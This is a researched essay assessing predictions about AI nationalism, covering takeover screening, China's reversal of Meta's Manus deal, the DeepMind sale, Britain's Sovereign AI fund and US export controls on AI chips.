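The American figures come from CFIUS, and the European ones from the law firm Gide's *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union* (2026), which summarises the Commission's annual report. For Britain, the number of notifications comes from Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), and the law firm Katten reports that eight of the nine final orders let the deal proceed.

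Differences in the totals mostly reflect filing rules. Britain received almost four times as many filings as the United States, but 1,135 of the British filings were compulsory. The British government called in 54 of the 1,220 notified deals it reviewed, according to Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*. Final orders fell from 17 to nine in a year, even though notifications rose by about 15%.

The EU total rose by half from 3,136 in 2024, probably in part because some countries had just started screening. France attaches conditions much more often than the EU average. In 2025 it received 418 filings, decided that 167 deals fell within its rules, and attached conditions to about half of those.

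CFIUS investigations in the United States show little sign of a surge after Hogarth's essay. CFIUS opened 172 investigations into notices filed in 2017 and 114 into those filed in 2025. Some of the fall is due to FIRRMA, which lengthened the initial review from 30 days to 45 and let more companies use the short declaration. Chinese buyers have also largely stayed away from sensitive companies. They appeared in only eight of the 166 deals involving American critical technology companies in 2025, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress*.

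#### AI companies and chip companies

The American report sorts deals by industry codes, and none of the codes is for AI. But presidents have to announce their decisions, so the nine prohibitions in cases filed from 2016 to 2025 are public. Four concerned chips: Aixtron, Lattice Semiconductor, Qualcomm and Emcore's chip business. President Trump issued the Emcore order in January 2026, telling the Chinese-controlled buyer to give up the business. The other five prohibitions concerned hotel software, the video app Musical.ly, land near a missile base, US Steel (a sale that Trump later allowed) and a maker of video-wall equipment.

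None of the nine targets was mainly an AI developer, though Musical.ly came closest. The Chinese company ByteDance bought it in 2017 and merged it into TikTok, which uses machine learning to choose videos. In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to undo the purchase, but the government did not enforce the order.

In Britain, AI was the fifth most common sector for call-ins in 2024–25, according to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report*. Britain's best-known forced sale, however, was of a chip factory. In November 2022, the government ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell Newport Wafer Fab. The EU's figures do not identify targets, so they cannot show how many prohibitions involved AI.

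There have been few AI cases partly because governments use screening mainly against China, while American companies are the most likely foreign buyers of European AI start-ups. American investors made 30% of foreign acquisitions in the EU in 2025, 716 deals in all. Hogarth worried about American buyers too, and asked what Britain would do if Amazon, Google or Tencent offered billions for one of its AI companies. A screening system that treats American buyers as friendly will rarely stop the American purchases he worried about.

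### How China undid the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding or market research with little supervision. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025. The agent runs on Western language models because the company does not build its own.

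In July 2025 Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, where its parent company reincorporated. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, writes that the move bypassed both American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on transferring intellectual property and capital abroad. Meta acquired Manus on 29 December for about $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

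In January 2026, China announced that it would examine whether the sale complied with its laws. The inquiry escalated in March, when the authorities summoned two of the three founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for questioning and barred them from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *Meta has cut Manus off from its internal systems* (2026).

In a one-line statement on 27 April, the NDRC said it would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus" and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. It gave no reasons, according to the Associated Press report *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026). The Next Web later wrote that the NDRC had found violations of rules on foreign investment and technology exports. That is plausible given the commerce ministry's earlier statements, but the public order contained no such explanation. Meta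 maintained that it had complied fully with the law.

By then Meta owned the company, the previous investors had received their money, and Manus staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices. At the start of June Meta cut Manus off from its internal data and stopped Meta employees from using the agent for internal projects. The founders sought about $1 billion from outside investors to help buy the company back. Later that month The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors would take part in the buyback and that Manus might become a joint venture incorporated in China.

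The buyback went through in August, also for $2 billion. Caixin Global's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) lists Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG among the buyers. Manus told users that it would delete some of the data generated since Meta acquired it. By early September it was operating independently again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

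The buyback left Chinese investors with more influence over Manus than they had before Meta bought it. Manus's largest shareholder before the sale was Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. Benchmark did not join the buyback, and Tencent took over its former stake and became the largest shareholder. But China could not recover everything, because Meta had owned Manus for five months before setting up the data barrier, and Meta's engineers presumably remember what they learned.

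Governments rarely undo the sale of one foreign company to another. China could do it because the founders and the technology came from China, and because two of the founders were in the country and could not leave. CFIUS has no such power over a seller's founders. Meta also risked losing advertising revenue from Chinese companies, which buy a lot of ads from it. China has since adopted tougher outbound rules that cover technology, talent and intellectual property of Chinese origin wherever a company is incorporated.

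Manus fits Hogarth's words "perhaps even reversed" well, but differs from the example he gave. He imagined Britain buying DeepMind from Google, years after the sale, to make it independent. China instead ordered the reversal and left private investors to find the money. Manus is also less important than DeepMind, because it depends on other companies' models.

Manus would not have satisfied the prediction in Hogarth and Benaich's 2018 report either, even without the one-year deadline. They predicted that an OECD government would block the purchase, and China is not an OECD member.

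### Nvidia's bid for Arm

A government can also stop a takeover with competition law. In September 2020 Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most AI models, agreed to buy the British chip designer Arm for $40 billion. Arm was already under foreign control, because the Japanese company SoftBank had owned it since 2016.

Arm licenses its designs to many of Nvidia's competitors, who feared that Nvidia would restrict their access or learn their plans if it bought Arm. The European Commission opened an in-depth competition inquiry in October 2021, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the deal that December. Britain investigated both competition and national security under an older merger law, because its new screening act had not come into force. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the sale in February 2022, citing regulatory difficulties, before any of these authorities reached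 a final decision.

Hogarth might have wanted this outcome, since no technology giant acquired Arm. But it is weak evidence for his theory, because the American regulator was trying to stop an American company from gaining control of a technology that most of the world's chipmakers use, which is the opposite of supporting a national champion. Britain's security concerns may have added to the pressure, but the competition case was so strong that nobody can tell whether those concerns would have been enough on their own.

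### The cost of screening

Founders and investors in start-ups often make their money by selling to a larger company. If a government might forbid the sale, investors will pay less for a stake or put their money elsewhere, and ambitious founders may start their companies in another country. Screening also causes delay. US government shutdowns in 2025 and 2026 paused the deadlines for active CFIUS cases for more than 120 days in total.

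Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the order would probably chill China's AI sector. That was a guess made on the day of the order, but the reasoning is sound. A Chinese founder who hopes to sell to an American company now has good reason to leave before building anything in China. If enough founders leave, China will lose some of the talent the policy was meant to keep.

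The case for screening foreign takeovers is that a government can't take knowledge back once a buyer has copied a model or learned how a team works. Reviewing a sale beforehand is a small burden by comparison, and a country can often accept the investment while setting conditions that protect the sensitive part of the business. Competition law is a poor substitute because a foreign buyer with no rival product may raise no competition problem.

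European figures suggest that routine screening deters few investors. Foreign acquisitions in the EU rose by 4% in 2025 while governments were screening more cases, and France remained Europe's top destination for foreign investment for the seventh year in a row. In Britain, 98.9% of deals went ahead without intervention. These figures aren't conclusive, because they leave out companies that founders started elsewhere and offers that buyers never made, but they make it hard to believe that a review with clear deadlines and few refusals does great harm.

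The Manus case is different because China intervened after the sale, gave no public reasons and stopped founders from travelling. Investors can hardly plan for this the way they can for a 45-day review. The objection therefore seems strong against China's handling of Manus but fairly weak against the British and European systems.

### Verdict

The prediction that states would do more to block foreign takeovers of AI companies, and foreign investment in them, partly came true. Governments gave themselves much wider powers and used them repeatedly on chip companies, but they rarely stopped the sale of a company that develops AI. The trend was visible by June 2018. France had promised new rules, Congress was considering FIRRMA, and the United States had blocked several chip deals.

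Hogarth's more tentative prediction, that leaders would consider reversing acquisitions of AI start-ups, came true. It took nearly eight years, longer than "the next few years" usually means. The United States had forced foreign buyers to give up companies before 2018, but there was no visible trend of doing this with AI companies, so Hogarth deserves more credit for this prediction than for the first.

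## DeepMind and the British companies named in the essay

Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind was the acquisition Hogarth most wanted Britain to consider reversing. He also asked whether, with hindsight, Britain should have blocked the sale.

He gave the price as £400 million. Google confirmed the purchase at the time but would not disclose the price, and Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, cited an American report of $400 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026) puts the price at $650 million, or about £400 million at early 2014 exchange rates.

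### Could Britain have stopped the sale?

The British government probably could not have blocked Google's purchase of DeepMind under the law of 2014. Ministers could intervene in a merger on national security grounds, but generally only if the target had British turnover above £70 million or the merger gave the buyer at least a quarter of some British market. DeepMind had almost no revenue. *Should we break up Google DeepMind*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, points out that no American, European or British competition regulator examined the purchase, because valuable start-ups with low revenues fall below the thresholds for review.

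Parliament paid little attention to the sale. According to a chapter in the collection that Kak introduced, it came up in the House of Lords several months after it was final, during a general debate on research spending.

The 2021 screening law would not help Britain recover DeepMind now, because it applies only to sales completed since November 2020. The government would need either a special Act of Parliament or a willing seller.

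### What Britain gained and lost

The case for the sale is mainly about money and computing power. According to a biography by Sebastian Mallaby, described in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis knew when he sold that the AI race would go to whoever could afford it. Elon Musk offered an alternative but could not guarantee the same access to computing power, according to 24/7 Wall St.

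At that point DeepMind was known for a program that learned to play Atari video games, and AlphaGo was two years away. Hogarth estimated that an independent DeepMind would have had to raise nearly half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 to do the same work. He thought this would have been very hard in 2014, when investors rarely put that much money into companies without revenue. He concluded that the founders had probably chosen their best option.

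Keeping DeepMind independent would have become even more expensive after the 2018 essay. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Google's money also supported AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for it.

OpenAI and Anthropic show that a leading laboratory can exist outside a technology giant, though both have taken billions of dollars from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A British DeepMind would probably have had to do something similar, which would have left it only partly independent.

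Britain, however, lost a share of the profits. *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste*, an August 2026 Bloomberg column in ThePrint, notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth about $400 billion when it bought DeepMind and has gained about $4 trillion since. If DeepMind accounts for just 1% of Alphabet's present value, it is worth some $44 billion, nearly 70 times its sale price, and would rank in the top quarter of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The 1% is only an illustration, though, and DeepMind might be worth much less without Google's chips and customers.

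Britain lost control more slowly. For years Hassabis led DeepMind from London, and DeepMind took over Alphabet's other AI work, which the column describes as a British takeover from the inside. That changed on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs DeepMind, works in California and reports to Google's chief executive. Employees see the change as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, according to *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026). The Bloomberg column argues that this matters for the wider economy because other well-paid jobs and related businesses tend to gather around the people who make a company's decisions.

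The loss of bargaining power worries Tom Tugendhat, a former Conservative security minister. In *The Two Empires of AI*, he and the technology entrepreneur Christopher Ahlberg write that although DeepMind is based in King's Cross, sovereignty over it lies in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters. They write that DeepMind's talent serves American strategic priorities and would be subject to American export controls in a crisis.

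Britain still has some influence. Google committed £5 billion to the country in 2025, partly for AI infrastructure and research (Fortune, 2025). Hogarth joined the government in 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models. But these arrangements depend largely on Google's cooperation, which Google could withdraw more easily than a British owner could.

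### The founders tried to leave

DeepMind's leaders also had doubts about Google's control. 新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that in 2014 the founders required Google to create an independent ethics board, never use the technology for military purposes or surveillance, and leave the laboratory considerable autonomy. The ethics board met once, and Google never published its membership. In 2024 DeepMind employees wrote a letter asking the company to end military access to their technology. Three months later, they had received no substantive answer.

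DeepMind's leaders spent several years negotiating for independence from Google. Their plan involved $5 billion, of which the investor Reid Hoffman promised $1 billion, and a board with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and outsiders. Google refused because AI had become too important to its search and cloud businesses, and the talks ended in 2021. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

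This episode supports Hogarth's belief that independence was valuable, since the people running DeepMind wanted it. It also supports his guess that Google was unlikely to sell at any price, which makes his proposal less practical. Britain would have had to force the sale, and might then have owned a laboratory whose researchers could resign and return to Google, which had the computers they needed.

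### British politicians' second thoughts

In 2018, whenever Hogarth asked Conservative MPs about such ideas, they brought up British Leyland, a carmaker that kept losing money after the state rescued it in 1975. In 2023 the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI. Verdict's *UK's over-dependence on Google's DeepMind harms its global AI competitiveness* presents their proposal as a response to American and Chinese dominance of AI research.

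In 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a complaint much like Hogarth's. He said that Britain had for too long produced scientific ideas and then watched other countries build the industries, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Yet the government still counts DeepMind as a national achievement. The website of the UK Sovereign AI Fund, a state investment fund, lists AlphaFold, which the Google-owned laboratory announced six years earlier, among the inventions "built here".

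### What happened to the five companies

Hogarth named five other British companies and said that, at present, the government would do nothing if Amazon, Google or Tencent made them a multi-billion-dollar offer.

| Company | After June 2018 | Buyer and price | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prowler (decision-making software) | Changed its name to Secondmind in 2020 and moved into software for car engineers | No known takeover | None needed |
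| Graphcore (AI chips) | Reached a valuation of $2.8 billion in 2020, then ran short of money | SoftBank of Japan, 2024, reportedly about $600 million | Let the sale proceed |
| Ocado (warehouse robots and online groceries) | Joined the FTSE 100 in June 2018; rumours of American bids in 2023 | No offer followed the rumours | None needed |
| Darktrace (cybersecurity) | Listed its shares in London in 2021 | Thoma Bravo, an American private equity firm, 2024, $5.3 billion | Let the sale proceed |
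| BenevolentAI (drug discovery) | Listed in Amsterdam in 2022 at about €1.5 billion; its shares then collapsed | Merged into Osaka Holdings, a private company in Luxembourg, in 2025 | No intervention |

Hogarth described all five as independent start-ups, but Ocado had been a listed company since 2010, so a bidder could appeal directly to its shareholders.

Hogarth was right that the government would not block takeovers of these companies, even after it gained the power to do so. But technology giants did not make the offers he feared. Only Darktrace attracted a multi-billion-dollar bid, from an investment firm with no AI laboratory.

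Graphcore is the most revealing case, because it made the kind of technology that governments now compete over. It had raised about $700 million from investors, more than the reported sale price, and it warned in its 2022 accounts that it might not survive without new funding. Blocking the sale could therefore have put the company out of business. Graphcore lacked customers, and in 2023 it asked the government to reserve part of its supercomputer budget for British chips, but Britain built its largest AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, with Nvidia chips.

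### Public money for British AI companies

In January 2025 the government published an AI plan by Matt Clifford, the investor who had praised Hogarth's essay in 2018. Clifford proposed a state unit to secure Britain a stake in the most advanced AI, and the unit became Sovereign AI. The name refers to AI whose computing power, data, models or staff a state can control without depending on a foreign government or company.

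The unit, which has a total budget of £500 million, announced its first group of companies on 16 April 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026). It works like a venture capital firm, investing £1 million to £10 million in each start-up in return for shares. It can also give each company up to a million hours of processing on the AI chips in public supercomputers, and faster visas for staff from abroad.

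The UK's sovereign AI fund first invested in Callosum, whose software runs AI programs across different kinds of chips, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*. By late July the fund had bought stakes in three start-ups for undisclosed sums, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026). In the autumn it invested in more companies, including Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines, and Agon, which builds a virtual battlefield for testing military AI. Agon raised $70 million in that round at a valuation of $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

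The largest round was for Fractile, a chip designer in London and Bristol, which raised more than £500 million in November 2026 at a valuation above £5 billion. The state-owned British Business Bank also invested. The government did not announce the size of its stake. If Sovereign AI kept to its usual limit of £10 million, it bought less than 0.2% of Fractile, which would give it little say over a future sale. CapitalG, which belongs to DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, also invested, so Alphabet has a stake in a company that Britain is backing to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

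The government has also started to buy from such companies. On 6 December it announced £146.8 million in contracts to buy hardware early from three British chip companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). This is roughly the help that Graphcore had asked for. A guaranteed customer may matter more to a chip start-up than a small shareholder does, because it gives other buyers some evidence that the product works.

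#### How much money it is

In June 2026 the government announced £1.1 billion for AI hardware (Koopman, 2026, *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race*). SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a plan of the same size, with £750 million for a national supercomputer and British chips, so this is probably the same money. The October Budget provided over £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*).

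Much of the Budget money will not go to companies. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, listed £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for the AI Security Institute. She put the increase for Sovereign AI at £60 million, but the Cabinet Office put it at £140 million after the Budget. The sum may have grown in the two days between her article and the Budget, or the two figures may not be for the same thing.

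In 2018, Hogarth asked what would happen if Britain spent closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion on AI, instead of about £500 million over several years. Sovereign AI's original budget was also £500 million. Alphabet expected to invest $175–185 billion in 2026, almost all of it in AI infrastructure, which is equivalent to spending the whole British fund about every day and a half. In September, British technology executives asked the government for £20 billion (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*).

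A small fund can still be useful if it avoids competing directly with Alphabet. Sovereign AI says it wants new kinds of models that do not need the budgets of the largest cloud companies, and £10 million can make a real difference to a company with a dozen employees. But the fund could not have kept DeepMind independent, because the spending Hogarth estimated for DeepMind's first four years after the sale would have used up most of it.

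### Verdict

Hogarth wanted Britain to adopt a more ambitious national strategy, invest public money in British AI companies and protect them. By December 2026, Britain had partly followed this advice. It now buys shares in AI start-ups and orders their chips, but on a far smaller scale than he had in mind. It has the power to protect them from foreign buyers, but it allowed the foreign takeovers of Graphcore and Darktrace and made no attempt to buy back DeepMind.

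The trend was partly visible in June 2018. Britain had announced its AI spending plan that April, and two days before the essay appeared it made it easier for the government to review takeovers of small chip and quantum computing companies. Direct state investment in AI start-ups was much less visible, and Hogarth deserves some credit for arguing for it eight years before Sovereign AI began. His advice to invest has held up better than his interest in blocking sales, since none of the five companies he named would clearly have done better if the government had blocked its sale.

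## Export controls on AI chips

Hogarth thought a government could buy the computing power it needed. In 2018 the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it, which he considered small compared with national budgets. He therefore wrote that Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could in theory compete "head to head" with the United States and China. But only a few companies can design or make the best AI chips, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted who may buy them.

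Hogarth foresaw conflict over chips and blocked business partnerships, but not a licensing system based on a chip's performance, although there were precedents for one. In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel supply chips for several Chinese supercomputers. In April 2018, two months before Hogarth's essay, it banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, to punish the company for its conduct after it had violated sanctions. ZTE relied on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. Hogarth left the case out of his list of key events. The link between chips and AI was also publicly known. In March 2018, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) described how hardware influences both the speed of progress in machine learning and where people can use it.

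### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and what the buyer will do with it. Officials may weigh an application case by case or start from a "presumption of denial", which means they will almost certainly refuse it.

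Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government also claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. Controls that covered only goods shipped from the United States would achieve little, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips.

If a Chinese company asks TSMC to make a powerful enough AI chip, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it, even though neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States. The rule applies because TSMC's factory contains American machines, and the chip's designers probably used American software. TSMC has a strong reason to obey because it can't easily replace the machines, which is the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman described. In 2020 the United States used the rule to cut the Chinese technology company Huawei off from TSMC.

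However, a factory may not know who its real customer is. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo apparently turned up in a Huawei processor. Factories must now presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 the US government reduced the ways that designers in China and some other countries can overcome that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

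#### Measuring a chip

The rules distinguish powerful chips from ordinary ones mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so its TPP is the same. A company therefore can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at a different precision. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation, but TPP excludes this shortcut.

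TPP can also be added up across a data centre. A November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758).

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H100 | 15,820 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,820 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | No licence needed until April 2025; sales allowed again that summer |
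| H200 | 15,820 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Too powerful for case-by-case review |

TPP measures how fast a chip does arithmetic, but not how fast it fetches data from memory or exchanges data with other chips. Both of these speeds matter a great deal for AI, and Nvidia designed two chips to take advantage of their omission.

### From the first limits to the AI Diffusion Rule

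The October 2022 rules restricted machines for making advanced chips. They also covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast at arithmetic as the H100 but had slower connections to other chips, so Chinese companies could buy it without a licence.

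In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about connections. It also limited TPP per square millimetre, to stop companies from avoiding the rules by dividing one powerful chip into several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score was just below a new threshold of 2,400. The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but its fast memory made it useful for running trained models. In December 2024 the government extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need, most of which comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung.

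Each of these rules was aimed mainly at China. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, his administration published a much broader one, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups:

- A small group of close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips fairly freely. For certain transactions, JD Supra explains, the buyer had to promise not to pass the chips on to a country outside the group, or to rent them out there.
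- Most countries faced a national limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre companies had separate allowances.
- China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained cut off.

The rule also covered the trained parameters of some advanced AI models. Singapore, one of the countries that Hogarth thought could compete on computing power, was in the middle group. The United States would have decided how many chips Singapore could buy, however much Singapore's government was willing to spend.

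Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

### The reversals on China

The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which stopped sales. By July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had persuaded the president to allow them again. He argued that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if China went without them, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

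Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. The rule that put this into effect appeared in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 TPP and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must meet several conditions:

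- Sales must not delay any American customer's order.
- Total shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number that the company ships to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

Because of the testing condition, chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China, which lets the US government collect a 25% tariff on them.

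This January policy still governs sales of such chips to China, since the changes of November 2026 left case-by-case review in place. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial. So do shipments of the H200 to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, which means a Chinese company is more likely to get a licence for H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

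Permission led to few sales at first. Officials approved ten Chinese buyers, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July 2026 he told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the Chinese government was probably the main obstacle.

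### Megaspeed and the remote-access rule

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in another country. American rules controlled where chips went and who received them, but using a chip over the internet generally did not count as an export.

Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. In three years it went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to CNN reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

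American investigators suspect that Megaspeed also sent chips to China itself, which would be smuggling. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). The Justice Department later took over the case. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere.

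Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections by the Commerce Department, the Malaysian government and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia also said investigators had "debunked" the claims, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia's statement is hard to reconcile with its decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, although it may have stopped only as a precaution. In November 2026 the American agencies were still referring to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

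By then the case had become a scandal. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, was passing information to Beijing. It also reported that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. He acknowledged to Nvidia that the relationship had been intimate and resigned on 12 November, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). China's embassy called the allegations groundless smears, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that the relationship had compromised its secrets or national security. Whether or not the allegations about Megaspeed were true, his resignation removed the American industry's most effective advocate of selling to China.

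Four days after Huang resigned, the government released new rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. They require a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rules make an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

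The rules also require licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales, so an American cloud company can get chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The rules are aimed at China but also favour American companies, and they fit both Aaronson's narrow definition of AI nationalism and Hogarth's broad one.

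The limit of 12,000,000 TPP lets Chinese developers run many experiments and train smaller models. But 758 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the general threshold in the American ban on investing in Chinese AI. That is too slow for a company trying to keep up with the best models.

A company could also rent computing power from several providers, staying just under the limit with each. The rules add up computing power across data centres that operate as one, but apparently not across unconnected ones. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because training needs fast connections between chips, but it could work well for serving customers, since separate chips can handle different customers' requests.

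The new rules also show divisions within the US government, so Ding's warning against treating China as a single actor applies to the United States too. The Commerce Department issued the rules, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote them and directed the work. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

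Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access to chips, and senators have proposed measures to track chips, let Congress review licences for exports to China, and make the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on chipmaking machines.

### China's countermeasures

China has its own chokepoint in minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in chips and weapons. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets and electronics. Some applied to goods that foreign companies made with small amounts of Chinese material, much like the American rule on foreign-made chips.

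China suspended both measures the next month under a trade truce. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire in late November 2026, and the two governments have until 10 January 2027 to extend the truce. China's commerce ministry threatened further countermeasures over the remote-access rules.

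China has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips. In July 2025 Lutnick said the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were angry and told developers not to buy the H20, and Phenomenal World reports that the internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

By August 2026 China was allowing some imports of the H200, but only under Chinese licences. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Hong Kong was an obvious place to put them, because American export rules treat it as part of China and Chinese officials can still control what crosses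 into the mainland.

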